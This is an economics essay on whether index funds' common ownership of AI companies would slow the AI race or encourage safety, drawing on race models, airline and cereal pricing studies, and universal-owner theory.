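Even with κ at 1, the delay in the example still costs 3, so it is worthwhile only if the owner also benefits from the added safety. Common ownership increases that benefit, because an accident at one AI company can hurt the others by alarming customers and bringing in strict regulation, and a large enough disaster would destroy the value of all of them.

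Suppose the delay reduces the expected loss from accidents by *S* at each of the two companies. The first company's managers will accept it if *S* + κ(*S* + 7) is greater than 10. This requires *S* to be more than 10 when κ is 0, more than about 9 when κ is 0.06, and more than 1.5 when κ is 1. A common owner would therefore accept many, but not all, of the precautions that a company acting alone would reject.

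*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company can improve its position in a race by spending less on safety, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. This can continue until winning is barely worth it. A shareholder who owned all the companies would bear every competitor's costs in that race.

No published model of an AI race seems to include common-ownership weights. The closest work compares racing companies with companies that maximise their joint profit, as managers would if every weight κ were 1.

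Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three AI labs. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Faster labs have better odds of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, but speed leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

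In Gan's model, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared rule that maximised their joint profit, they would spend 0.06% of their computing power on that research, take 69 months to finish and have a 6% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, because the 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is more useful for explaining why racing labs go faster than would maximise their joint profit.

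Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the amount by which a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25%, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future profits. For a racing lab, it is 8.3%. Half a percentage point of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5 points arise because a lab that gets ahead takes the prize from the others.

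A common owner would object to both. Gan's labs have no shareholders, but adding them takes only a little algebra. Let each lab's managers put a weight κ on the payoff of each rival. When their lab improves its odds of the prize, they now subtract κ times what the rivals lose, so the contest counts for only 1 − κ as much. They also count the danger to their own lab plus κ times the danger to each of the other two. The racing hurdle becomes

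(0.75% + (1 − κ) × 7.5%) / (1 + 2κ).

This gives Gan's racing hurdle at κ = 0 and the common rule's hurdle at κ = 1. The research shares and catastrophe probabilities in the table's two middle rows are interpolations between cases that Gan reports.

| Profit weight κ at all three labs | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
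| 0.06 | 7.0% | about 27% | about 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | about 2% | about 28% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

A weight of 0.06 has a larger effect here than in the delay example. This is mainly because, in Gan's calibration, the benefit of one more month changes little over a wide range of speeds, so a slightly lower hurdle leads to a much slower race. It is also because all three labs have the weight. A different calibration could easily make the effect of 0.06 negligible.

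The owner's wish to slow down depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%, and the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Below about 12%, the model's labs don't race at the assumed speed, however strong the contest between them.

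A common owner's wish for a slower race also depends on whether labs learn about safety in the extra time. If they learn nothing, a slower race only prolongs their exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule doesn't slow them down. So a common owner wants a slower race only if it believes both that the danger is large and that time reduces it, and owning shares in every lab doesn't give an index manager either belief.

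Joint ownership can even favour speed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies deploy AI that may be unsafe. Competition can make them deploy too early, because being first is an advantage. But it can also make some of them wait too long, because they would rather let a rival run the experiment and learn from the result. A common owner gains from what all its companies learn, so in the second case it would want one of them to go ahead.

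Companies may also slow down without a common owner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking companies that push AI capabilities forward while safety improves at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits. In one possible pattern, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. A company that is behind keeps racing. If the two are level, both pause, unless they are already too far beyond the safety threshold, in which case both race. Fear of losing everything can therefore partly substitute for common ownership, at least between two companies that can see each other's progress.

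### Why softer competition is not the same as safety

Most of the theory concerns prices and output. If common ownership led Microsoft and Amazon to compete less for cloud customers, renting AI would cost more and some customers would use less of it, but the models would be no safer.

The extra profit might even pay for larger training runs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner in expectation. Whether it also makes AGI more likely to end in disaster depends on how many companies are racing.

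The same model partly supports the idea that less rivalry means more safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, having more companies means more spending on speed and less on safety, so consolidation can help in some circumstances. Past a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. But common ownership doesn't put research budgets under a single board, as a merger does. Each company's board still sets its own budget, and if it charges customers more, it has no obligation to spend the extra money on safety.

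Common ownership could reduce the kinds of safety that customers pay for, such as reliable answers and protection of their data. *Characteristics Design* (2026), a theoretical study of how companies choose product features, finds that the industry's supply of features common to all products is proportional to 1 / (1 + κ), so it falls by half when κ goes from 0 to 1. Companies that gain less from winning each other's customers have less reason to offer them something better, such as a more reliable chatbot.

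The formula leaves out other harms. Schmalz points out in a later set of slides, *Common and Universal Ownership* (2023), that the Big Three's funds hold competitors and many other kinds of public companies, but not consumers, workers or the environment. If an AI system injures people and no company in the portfolio pays for it, no profit changes, so a profit weight of 1 does no more to discourage the harm than a weight of 0. Damage to the rest of the portfolio could matter to an index manager, but that argument doesn't depend on common ownership of competitors.

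### Chips, shared discoveries and wages

Common owners also hold shares in the companies that supply AI developers. In *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, two investors each own half of a lithium refinery. One also owns the mine that supplies it, and the other owns a competing refinery. By the formula, the shared refinery gives a dollar of profit at the mine or at its competitor the same weight as a dollar of its own. Such weights discourage a company from competing with its rival but encourage it to buy from its supplier.

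Nvidia is like the mine, because it sells chips to the other four companies. The Big Three own such similar fractions of Microsoft and Nvidia that Microsoft's estimated weight on Nvidia's profit is 0.98. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new training cluster would cost Microsoft 10 and earn it 8, and that Nvidia would make a profit of 6 on the chips. Microsoft would lose 2 on the cluster. But with Nvidia's profit weighted at 0.98, the purchase is worth about 3.9, so Microsoft's managers should buy it.

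Safety delays look worse to a shareholder in all three companies for the same reason. If the delay in the earlier example cancelled chip orders that would have earned Nvidia 4, it would cost an equal owner of all three 7 instead of 3. The loss would be smaller if the orders were only postponed or the rival bought the chips instead. An index manager with large holdings in both AI developers and their main supplier therefore has a reason to favor an expensive race, as long as the money goes to companies in its portfolio.

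Shared discoveries give a shareholder who owns every competitor another reason to want more research. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) models companies that decide how much to produce and how much to spend on cost-reducing research. Competitors learn from each other's research, a benefit economists call a spillover. When spillovers are large, an increase in common ownership generally raises both research and output. When they are small, it lowers both. In between, research rises and output falls.

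Suppose that a research project costs a lab 10, earns it 6, and earns its competitor another 6 because the competitor learns from it. A lab that ignores its competitor's profit won't do the research, but one that gives that profit a weight κ above two thirds will, because 6 + 6κ is then more than 10. AI discoveries spread fast through published papers, employees who change jobs and rivals who study released models, so these spillovers are probably large.

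The research in this example could be a defence against misuse that every lab can copy, in which case common owners would be funding safety. But it could equally be a cheaper way to train powerful models. Common owners have the same reason to fund both, and customers are more willing to pay for the second.

Gan reaches a very different result about shared discoveries. If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each lab would bear all the danger its research added. The two models disagree because a discovery in López and Vives's model only lowers rivals' costs, while in Gan's it also brings everyone closer to a catastrophe. A common owner who believed López and Vives's version would therefore want more capability research, and one who believed Gan's would want much less.

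The best case for common owners is probably joint safety work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that labs can avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safer AI, although antitrust law makes them wary of doing so. Joint work suits a common owner because it avoids paying several companies to solve the same problem, and every holding benefits from the result. It also lets every company keep its place in the race, so it doesn't slow the race down.

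Common ownership may also increase demand for AI from companies that don't develop it. Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues consider companies that hire from the same local labour market. When one hires more workers, the others have to pay higher wages too. If the same shareholders own the other companies, it therefore has a reason to hire fewer people and automate more. They found this pattern in American patent and employment data from investor mergers between 1990 and 2010. If this still holds, index ownership gives employers an extra reason to buy AI that replaces workers, which makes that AI more profitable to develop.

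### Rivals outside the portfolio

In the safety-delay example, the 7 went to a company that the index managers also owned. If it had gone to a private lab they didn't own, the delay would have cost them the full 10, as it would any other shareholder. In general, if a fraction *s* of the lost business goes to companies in the portfolio, the net cost is 10 − 7*s*κ. If κ is 1 and half the lost business goes to companies outside the portfolio, the net cost is 6.5.

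Much of the competition is outside the portfolio or only partly in it. When a dollar of profit moves from Alphabet to OpenAI, the Big Three's funds lose about 18 cents and get about 6 back through Microsoft. When it moves to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that a hedge fund owns, they get nothing back. The Big Three's international funds hold some publicly traded Chinese technology companies, but American index funds own far more of Alphabet than of any Chinese competitor.

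If Anthropic and OpenAI go public and join the main indexes, index funds will hold shares in more of the competing companies. Their managers would then have more reason to want a slower race, but they would still have little voting power over the labs.

Outside rivals also reduce what a delay can achieve. When only one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement if the rule bound all three. An index manager who persuaded Microsoft but not Meta or a private lab would be in roughly this position. Its funds would bear the cost of Microsoft's delay, while any safety gained would benefit everyone, including people who own no shares.

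UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies competitors should slow down too when one company makes a convincing commitment to caution. Gan finds that small steps by one lab can make rivals either slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what the labs keep whether they win or lose. A large shareholder of several labs might help make commitments to caution believable because it could make the same request to each board, but it couldn't do this at a lab where it holds no shares.

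In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world, including America's competitors, buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Foreign investors would then profit from American success and might be less eager to enter a dangerous race with the United States. This is the closest published argument to the idea that common ownership could slow AI, although Bostrom relies on the rivals' own wish for profit and influence and uses no profit weights. He thinks the effect today would be far too weak to make rival countries give up their own AI projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He suggests it could matter more if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

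## Does common ownership change how companies compete?

The profit-weight formula describes what a company's managers would do if they served the wider interests of all their shareholders. Economists have tested whether managers behave this way, mostly by looking at prices. The best-known study found that common ownership raised American air fares by 3 to 7%. Other economists reanalysed the same kind of data and found no effect. A study of breakfast cereal found that manufacturers largely ignore their rivals' profits. Research on drug makers covers decisions closer to those AI companies face, such as which products to develop and launch.

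### The airline study

In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu chose to study airlines because each route is a separate market with public fare data. They combined a 10% sample of US airline tickets from 2001 to 2014 with the shareholdings that investors report on Form 13F.

To measure common ownership on a route, they modified the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the standard measure of market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squared market shares, so two airlines with half a route each give 50² + 50², or 5,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The modified index, or MHHI, is

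Σ s(j)² + Σ s(j) s(k) κ(jk),

where s(j) is airline *j*'s market share in per cent and κ(jk) is the weight it puts on airline *k*'s profit. The second sum covers every pair of different airlines, counted once in each direction. Economists call it the MHHI delta, and it is the part that comes from common ownership. If two equal airlines each value a dollar of the other's profit at 40 cents, the delta is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.4, or 2,000. With weights of 1, the MHHI is 10,000, as if the airlines had merged.

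By 2014 the average delta was about 2,500. Under the merger guidelines of the time, regulators presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it added more than 200 points to an already concentrated market.

Azar and colleagues compared each route with itself over time. An increase in the delta from 0 to 2,000 was associated with fares about 4% higher and about 4% fewer passengers. The drop in passengers makes it less likely that investors had simply bought shares in airlines whose routes were about to become popular, because passenger numbers would then have risen along with fares.

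A stronger test needs a change in ownership that has nothing to do with air travel. One occurred in 2009, when BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors for $13.5 billion from Barclays, which needed money after the financial crisis. Airline shares were a tiny part of the deal, but the deal affected some airlines much more than others. Barclays had been AirTran's fifth-largest shareholder and BlackRock its 17th-largest, and together they would have been its second-largest. At American Airlines, only Barclays had a large stake, so combining the two firms' holdings made no difference.

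Azar and colleagues calculated how much the deal would add to the delta on each route, then compared the third of routes with the largest increases to the third with the smallest. The gap in fares between the two groups had shown no trend before the deal, but afterwards fares rose more in the first group. They estimate that the average increase in the delta, only 91 points, raised fares by about 0.5%. The same estimate, applied to the whole delta, implies that common ownership made fares 10 to 12% higher.

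The 0.5% is the safer figure, because the larger one extrapolates from a 91-point change to one more than twenty times as large. Even the evidence for the smaller effect is uneven. Azar and colleagues estimated it separately for each of the five years after the deal, and it was statistically significant in two of them.

### Did ownership raise fares, or did market shares?

A weakness of the MHHI is that it is calculated partly from market shares, which depend on fares. An airline that cuts its fares wins passengers, and this changes the index even if nobody buys or sells airline stock. A correlation between the MHHI and fares could therefore come from market shares alone.

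In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) tried to separate the effect of ownership from that of market shares. They calculated the delta once with real market shares and placebo ownership data, and once with real ownership data and market shares frozen at a single date. Fares were correlated with the first version but not the second, which suggests that market shares had produced the original result.

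In *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022), Azar and colleagues point out a flaw in the frozen version. When an airline left a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero without raising the shares of the remaining airlines. Suppose three airlines have equal shares of a route and each puts a weight κ on the others' profits. On a scale where a monopoly is 1, the delta is 2κ/3. If one airline leaves, the frozen version falls to 2κ/9, although nobody's ownership has changed. The measure therefore still depends on how many airlines fly the route.

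Azar and colleagues corrected this by tracking changes in ownership only among airlines that were on a route in two consecutive quarters. The correlation with fares reappeared, stronger than in their original study. The correction looks right, although *A Surrebuttal*, which Dennis co-wrote the same year, reaffirms Dennis's earlier conclusion. Azar and colleagues don't claim that the corrected correlation proves that ownership causes higher fares, because ownership could itself be responding to something else.

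The two groups also disagree about bankrupt airlines. In half the quarters studied, at least one major airline was in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little say. The original study assumed that shareholders kept their influence. Dennis and colleagues show, and Azar and colleagues accept, that assuming instead that they lost it makes the link between ownership and fares much weaker. The original result still holds when those quarters are left out, which removes the need to guess who was in control.

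In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017) object to the MHHI itself because the same MHHI can go with different prices. In their example of two companies with different costs, an MHHI of 6,000 is consistent with a price of either 0.462 or 0.467, depending on how much weight each company puts on the other's profit. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, paid for the work, though Kennedy and colleagues say the institute had no input into the analysis.

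They reproduced the airline result closely and then replaced the MHHI with averages of the profit weights. In the simplest version, fares still rose with common ownership. When they used only the ownership changes that came from the BlackRock deal and from airlines' membership of a stock index, fares fell as common ownership rose. They treated this result with caution because an average leaves out how each pair of airlines interacts.

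Kennedy and colleagues therefore built a model of how passengers choose flights and how airlines set fares. It included a parameter for the share of the common-ownership incentive that reaches an airline's managers. The data were consistent with none of the incentive reaching them, but not with all of it doing so.

Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, replies that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. Tecu, who co-wrote the original study, also cites Park and Seo, who found higher fares using a different model of the airline industry. But Tecu counts the simplest regressions by Kennedy and colleagues as support for the original result, even though the sign reversed in their more demanding version.

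### Owners of airlines own everything else too

Another problem is that the BlackRock deal happened around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2021 Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry argued that the crisis, which hit some companies harder than others, could have caused effects attributed to common ownership. Using a method less exposed to the crisis, they found little robust evidence that common ownership changes how companies behave. Tecu objects that they didn't study airline routes.

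Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, have since tested airline fares using Lewellen and Lowry's published list of mergers between financial institutions, so their result doesn't depend on one deal in one unusual year. They also extended the data to 2019 and added the shares that airlines' owners hold in other industries.

Those shares matter because cheap flights help other companies. Travellers have more money left for other products, and businesses spend less on travel. For similar reasons, Barbara Novick, then a vice chairman of BlackRock, argued in 2019 that index funds don't gain from weaker competition. Azar and Vives calculate that in 2014 United Airlines would have valued a dollar of other S&P 500 companies' profit at 31 cents, the same as a dollar of other airlines' profit.

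They found that fares rose with common ownership among airlines and fell with common ownership between airlines and other industries. The table below shows their estimates multiplied by the average profit weights in their data.

| Whose common ownership | Effect on fares through other airlines | Effect through other industries | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | +6.5% | −4.9% | +1.6% |
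| The Big Three | +9.9% | −8.9% | +1.0% |
| Everyone else | +2.6% | −1.0% | +1.5% |

The rows for the Big Three and everyone else come from a separate estimate, so they don't add up to the first row. Azar and Vives write in their abstract that Big Three ownership is associated with lower fares, but at these averages the two effects of that ownership nearly cancel, leaving fares about 1% higher. On many routes, the net effect is lower fares. Their introduction also says that fares fall with Big Three ownership when other industries are left out, but their results table shows fares rising in that case.

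### Breakfast cereal and the rise in profit weights

In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021), Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson avoided the MHHI. They used shop scanner data from 2007 to 2017 to estimate how readily shoppers switch between cereals. From these estimates, they calculated the profit margin each manufacturer would choose under different theories, such as that it cares only about its own profit or that it gives its rivals' profits the weights the formula implies.

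Subtracting the margin a theory predicts from the actual price gives an implied production cost, and a good theory should imply sensible costs. For example, the cost of making Wheaties shouldn't change with the price of rice, because Wheaties contains no rice.

The theory that manufacturers care only about their own profit did much better. Backus and colleagues rejected the idea that 30% or more of the common-ownership incentive reaches prices, but they couldn't tell smaller fractions from zero.

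The pattern across companies also contradicts the theory. Kellogg's has a large shareholder, the Kellogg Foundation, that doesn't own its rivals. Under the theory, Kellogg's should therefore compete harder than they do, but Backus and colleagues found that it had relatively high profit margins. Quaker Oats should have put a lot of weight on its rivals' profits, but it had low prices and margins. When Backus and colleagues applied the MHHI method to cereal, a 1,000-point increase was associated with prices 3 to 4% lower, which is more reason to distrust the index.

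These results are surprising because the incentives have grown so much. In earlier work, Backus and colleagues calculated that a typical S&P 500 company might have valued a dollar of a competitor's profit at close to 20 cents in 1980 and 70 cents in 2017. They derived both figures from shareholdings and an assumption about whose interests managers serve, so the figures estimate how strong the incentive would be and aren't evidence that anyone acts on it.

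The cereal study is the more convincing of the two tests because it compares complete theories of how companies set prices. But it covers only one industry, with slow-changing products, and its data don't rule out a small effect.

### Drug makers and innovation

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson's survey *The Common Ownership Hypothesis* (2019) lists less investment, less innovation and less entry into new markets among the possible effects of common ownership. Drug makers are a good place to look for effects on entry, because a cheap generic usually takes far more profit from the brand's maker than the generic's maker earns. An investor who owns both companies is better off if the generic never appears. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2018) found that generic makers were less likely to enter a market when they shared more owners with the brand's maker. A typical (one standard deviation)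 increase in common ownership reduced the chance of entry by about a tenth.

The economists Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor studied young drug companies and the venture capital funds that finance them. When a fund owned stakes in two competing companies and one pulled ahead, the fund tended to hold back the other by withholding money or redirecting its research. This is the clearest case of a common owner slowing one competitor's research. But venture capital funds often sit on the boards of these companies and decide whether to pay for the next stage of research, and index managers do neither.

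Common ownership can also increase research. In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?*, Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz found that common ownership is associated with more innovation where companies learn a lot from each other's discoveries, and with less where they mainly compete for the same customers. López and Vives's model predicts this pattern.

### How could a passive owner soften competition?

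Azar and colleagues argue that an index manager can soften competition between airlines by doing nothing. The manager doesn't set fares and rarely tells an airline how hard to compete. Executives have to work hard to cut costs and win customers, and an investor who owns shares in only one airline has a reason to push them, as some activist hedge funds do. An investor who owns shares in all of them has less reason to push, which leaves executives with what economists call a "quiet life".

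Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) developed this idea into a theory of executive pay. Suppose that a cost cut would raise a company's profits by 10 and lower its rivals' profits by 7, and that the executives would carry it out only if offered performance bonuses of 4. A shareholder who owns only this company gains 6 from offering the bonuses. A shareholder who also owns the same fraction of its rivals loses 1, and so prefers pay that depends less on performance. The executives then leave costs high, and prices stay high. This can happen without anyone discussing competition, because the shareholder only has to approve the pay package.

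Tecu reports that executives' total wealth depended less on their company's performance when the company shared more owners with its competitors. Earlier studies seemed to find the opposite, but they measured annual pay. Total wealth is probably the better measure, because an executive who already holds a lot of company stock cares about its price regardless of this year's bonus.

The law professors Scott Hemphill and Marcel Kahan, and separately David Walker, doubt the theory because a company usually gains more from becoming efficient than its rivals lose, so a common owner should still want efficiency. In the example above, the cost cut is worth 3 to a common owner before bonuses, so the argument depends on how much it costs to motivate executives. Hemphill and Kahan also think most of the other proposed mechanisms lack a strong theory, evidence that they are used, or both.

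Common owners also sometimes speak up. Tecu mentions investors pressing airlines on earnings calls to limit capacity, and common owners using meetings and letters to discourage shale companies from expanding production. General reminders about "discipline" might be enough to influence a company, but an owner who gives them is no longer passive. Kennedy and colleagues add that the law is an obstacle, because directors also have duties to shareholders who own no rivals and want their company to compete.

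### What carries over to AI

The airline and cereal studies concern prices, while the studies of drug makers and innovation concern which research projects companies fund and which products they launch. None of these studies measures how safe a product is or how long a company tests it before release. The drug studies offer the closest evidence on the pace of an AI race, but holding back the company that is behind does not slow the leader.

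If the cereal result held for AI, common ownership would encourage much less caution than the formula implies. In the earlier safety-delay example, a profit weight of 1 cut the net cost of the delay from 10 to 3. If the company's managers took into account less than 30% of that reduction, they would see a net cost of more than 7.9, and most delays would still look like a bad deal.

Any effect should also vary between companies. Azar and colleagues found a clear link between airline fares and common ownership only for each airline's two largest shareholders. Vanguard and BlackRock are the two largest shareholders in Microsoft and Nvidia, while the founders of Meta and Alphabet cast most of the votes at those companies.

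Azar and Vives use a measure of control that widens this difference. They count how often a shareholder's votes would decide an election if everyone else voted at random. BlackRock's 4.1% of the votes at Delta Air Lines in 2014 gave it 7.7% of the control, because the other shareholders were mostly small. A shareholder with more than half the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, has all the control. Meta's estimated weight on Microsoft's profit was about 8 cents on the dollar when control was proportional to votes. Under this measure it falls to zero, assuming Zuckerberg owns no significant stake in Microsoft.

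The pay mechanism has little effect at Meta either, because Zuckerberg's 13% stake ties his wealth to the company whatever the board pays him. It could matter more at Microsoft, but executives under less pressure to perform might just as easily put less effort into safety testing as slow down a launch.

Anthropic's listing could provide a test like the BlackRock deal, though a weak one. If index funds have to buy its shares, its common ownership will rise for a reason unrelated to its models, and researchers could check whether it then tests them for longer. The theory predicts no change, because outside shareholders will have almost no votes at Anthropic. A similar jump in index ownership at a company like Microsoft or Amazon would be a better test, but it is unlikely because the funds already own their full share of those companies and their stakes change slowly.

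## Does owning the whole market lead index managers to prevent harm?

A serious AI accident could hurt banks, airlines and hospitals that have no part in developing AI. An index fund owns shares in most of the large companies that would suffer, so it would share in their losses. Scholars call an investor this diversified a universal owner, and some argue that it should restrain any company whose risk-taking costs the rest of the portfolio more than it earns. The Big Three seem to have influenced companies' carbon emissions and the number of women on their boards, and in 2021 they helped a small activist fund win three seats on Exxon's board. But each time they could argue that the change was good for the company itself. There is no clear case of them sacrificing one company's profits to protect the others.

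### Why a universal owner should care

James Hawley and Andrew Williams popularized the idea in their book *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They wrote mainly about pension funds, which own small stakes in many companies for decades. Such a fund gains nothing when one of its companies pushes a cost onto another. Suppose a factory saves $1 million by polluting a river, and a brewery downstream spends $3 million cleaning the water. A fund that owns 1% of each company loses $20,000, while someone who owns only the factory is better off.

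Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Madison Condon (2021) argues that diversified investors should rationally want to stop the companies they own from imposing such costs on each other. She thinks this explains why large investors have pressed fossil-fuel producers to cut their emissions, a demand that makes little sense for an investor who cares only about those producers' profits.

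In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), Jeffrey Gordon, another law professor, argues that index-fund managers should use stewardship to reduce systematic risk, the kind that hits most companies at once. An investor with hundreds of companies can ignore a fire at one of them, because good luck at others makes up for it. Diversification can't remove systematic risk, though, and an index fund can't avoid it by selling shares. Gordon's examples are climate change, financial crises and social instability. The risk of an AI accident that damaged many industries at once would also be systematic.

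Gordon distinguishes this from the common-ownership theory, in which weaker competition makes shareholders richer at customers' expense. Preventing an economy-wide disaster protects customers and employees as well as shareholders.

### How much restraint would pay?

Suppose AI companies make up a third of an index portfolio, and a set of safety measures would reduce their value by 5%, after counting anything they gain from being safer. The portfolio would lose a third of 5%, or about 1.7%. It would come out ahead only if the measures prevented an expected loss of more than 2.5% in the other two thirds of the portfolio, because two thirds of 2.5% is also about 1.7%.

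More generally, if AI companies are a fraction *w* of the portfolio and restraint cuts their value by a fraction *c*, restraint benefits the portfolio only if it prevents an expected loss of more than *cw* / (1 − *w*) of the other companies' value.

| AI companies' share of the portfolio | Loss the others must be spared if restraint costs AI companies 5% | If it costs them 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
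| 33% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% |

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia made up 21% of Vanguard's American-listed shares at the end of 2025, which is the figure used in the top row. A third is a reasonable figure for a fund of large companies if we also count other chipmakers and the companies that build and equip data centres. The required benefit rises with the AI companies' share, so a universal owner has less reason to hold AI back as those companies make up more of the stock market.

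The expected loss from an AI disaster is its probability multiplied by its severity. If a disaster would halve the value of the other companies, restraint must reduce its probability by 5 percentage points to save them an expected 2.5% of their value. A manager who puts the probability at 10% might believe that safety measures could cut it to 5%. But a manager who puts it at 2% should reject restraint, because even eliminating the risk would save only 1%.

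Accounting for risk, as Gordon emphasizes, makes restraint somewhat more attractive, since most investors would give up some average return to avoid a crash. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about risk aversion, the required reduction in this example falls from 5 percentage points to about 4.1. The manager's estimate of the danger still matters far more than this adjustment for risk.

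The calculation also assumes that restraint at the companies in the portfolio removes the danger. In Gan's model of three racing labs, one lab slowing down alone achieved about 27% of the improvement that all three could achieve together. At that rate, a restraint worth 2.5% to the other companies if every lab adopted it would be worth only about 0.7% if one lab adopted it alone.

### What share prices leave out

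Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) gives the most detailed critique of the universal-owner argument. Portfolio primacy is his term for maximising the value of a whole portfolio, even at the expense of individual companies in it. The paper is about climate change, but much of its critique applies to AI.

The most basic problem, which Schmalz pointed out, is that index funds own companies, not the people those companies might harm. A fund might even prefer a solution that protects large companies and leaves everyone else exposed. Tallarita's climate example is a company that moves its offices away from the coast, which does nothing for the neighbours who stay. An AI equivalent would be expensive security software that protects big banks, but not small shops, from automated fraud.

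Owning the whole market gives index managers the least reason to prevent harm to people in poor countries. Tallarita found that the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds got 8% of their revenue from India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. Those regions have 52% of the world's population and produce 15% of its output.

A portfolio also can't lose more than its entire value. A disaster that bankrupted every company but killed nobody would cost it as much as one that killed everyone. A manager who cared only about expected portfolio value would therefore accept a 1% chance of human extinction in return for a gain of slightly more than 1% if humanity survived. The fund's savers would object, but expected portfolio value doesn't include the value of their lives.

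Smaller disasters pose a milder version of the same problem. Stock prices can recover within a few years of an event that people never recover from, in which case the portfolio loses much less than society does.

The other companies also gain from AI, which they use to cut costs and develop products. If the restraint in the example delayed benefits worth 1% of those companies' value, it would have to prevent a loss of 3.5% instead of 2.5%. An index manager who expects AI to raise profits across the economy could therefore oppose restraint for the same reason that universal-owner theory gives for supporting it. Some of those profits would come from employing fewer people, and the workers' lost wages are another cost that isn't reflected in the portfolio's value.

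Tallarita's point about time is much weaker for AI than for climate change, at least for a universal owner who thinks dangerous AI is close. He considers a fund that owns 1% of the economy and could help to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. The fund's share of that damage would be $10 billion. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which many economists favour for climate policy, avoiding that loss would be worth about $2.2 billion in 2023. At 7%, roughly what investors expect from the stock market, it would be worth only $55 million. If the same $10 billion loss came from AI in five years, avoiding it would be worth $9.1 billion at 2% and $7.1 billion at 7%.

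### One manager, many funds

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each manage many funds, and what helps a whole-market fund may hurt a fund that holds a single industry. To gauge this conflict, Tallarita took the three managers' 20 index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon and imagined a cut in emissions that would cost oil companies $1 trillion and benefit all other companies by $1.2 trillion. He spread both amounts in proportion to company size, so each oil company lost about 16.8% of its value and every other company gained about 1.1%.

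State Street's S&P 500 fund, which held $411.5 billion, gained $2.6 billion. But its energy fund, which held $25.3 billion, lost $4.2 billion, and State Street's funds as a group lost money from a measure that benefited the market. Vanguard's and BlackRock's funds gained overall. When Tallarita assumed instead that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the 20 funds lost money.

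The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose restraint costs AI companies 5% of their value and raises the value of all other companies by 3%. A $1 trillion fund with a third of its money in AI companies gains about $3.3 billion, while a $100 billion technology fund with 80% in them loses $3.4 billion. Any fund with more than 37.5% in AI companies loses, so a fund that tracks large companies wouldn't need to become much more concentrated to lose too.

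A manager has a legal duty to each fund separately, so in principle it should vote the technology fund's shares against the restraint and the broad fund's shares for it. But managers usually decide on votes centrally. Condon sees this as an advantage, because a central team can aim for the best result across all the funds, and regulators have rarely punished managers for conflicts in voting. Tallarita replies that investors in the losing funds would notice and take their money elsewhere. He is probably right about a manager that openly asked Nvidia to sell fewer chips. But if the request were less visible, such as one for independent safety tests, few investors would know that it had cost them money.

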